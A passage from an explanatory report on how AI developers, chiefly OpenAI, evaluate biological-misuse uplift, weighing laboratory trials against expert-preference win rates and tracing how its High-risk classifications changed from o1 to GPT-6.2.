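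Wrong choices therefore account for much of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues trace them partly to bad advice from the models. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. More than half of those with a workable plan still did not finish, so practical skill or time also mattered a great deal.

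Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could show more uplift. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but only another laboratory trial could show how many more people would succeed.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge OpenAI's reasoning more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on people's inexperience.

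The trial partly supports them. Its designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. However, learning individual skills is much easier than completing a whole project. Few people in either group completed all three core tasks, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

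### An early warning or the wrong measure

OpenAI suggested in the o1 card that the model's ability to help experts might be a "leading indicator" of what later models could do. A win rate could be useful in the same way. When specialists usually prefer a model's written instructions to those of experts, good instructions are no longer scarce, and anyone relying on that scarcity for protection should check what other barriers remain. The comparisons are also quicker and safer to run than a laboratory trial, so they can give an earlier warning.

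The case against using win rates to set a threshold is that no win rate corresponds to a known amount of help. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low when it matched the experts on accuracy, and o1-preview Medium when it won 72% of the time. These results don't show whether High should start at 80% or 95%, or whether any win rate could mark it.

A fixed cutoff could also have raised a false alarm. If OpenAI had treated a 70% win rate as proof of High risk, it would have held back o1-preview. But in Active Site's laboratory trial a year later, models released after o1, some of them stronger, did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks.

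These two views are compatible if a high win rate leads to more testing but does not determine the risk level by itself. Relying on an early warning is dangerous because a company may release the model before the slower test is finished, as OpenAI did with o1-preview.

### How OpenAI's classification has changed

By the following summer, OpenAI was putting less weight on hands-on skill as a barrier. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, June 2025) said that physical access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but that such barriers were "not absolute". OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the High level, which it now defined as giving novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. It still placed o3 below that level.

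A month later, OpenAI treated a new product as High in biology for the first time. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious.

| Model | Date | OpenAI's position on biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium |
| o3 | June 2025 | Below High |
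| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Meets the High threshold |

OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 and again wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI determined that both models "meet" the threshold, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The new wording does not seem to reflect a jump in test scores, because Mowshowitz notes that results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly.

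In 2025, OpenAI changed what it did when the evidence was inconclusive. In 2024, it kept o1 at Medium because it judged that models couldn't replace hands-on skill, although it had no laboratory trial to confirm this. With ChatGPT agent, it applied the stronger safeguards because it could not be confident that the model was below the threshold. Under the 2025 approach, a high win rate is a reason for caution even though it can't show that a novice would succeed.
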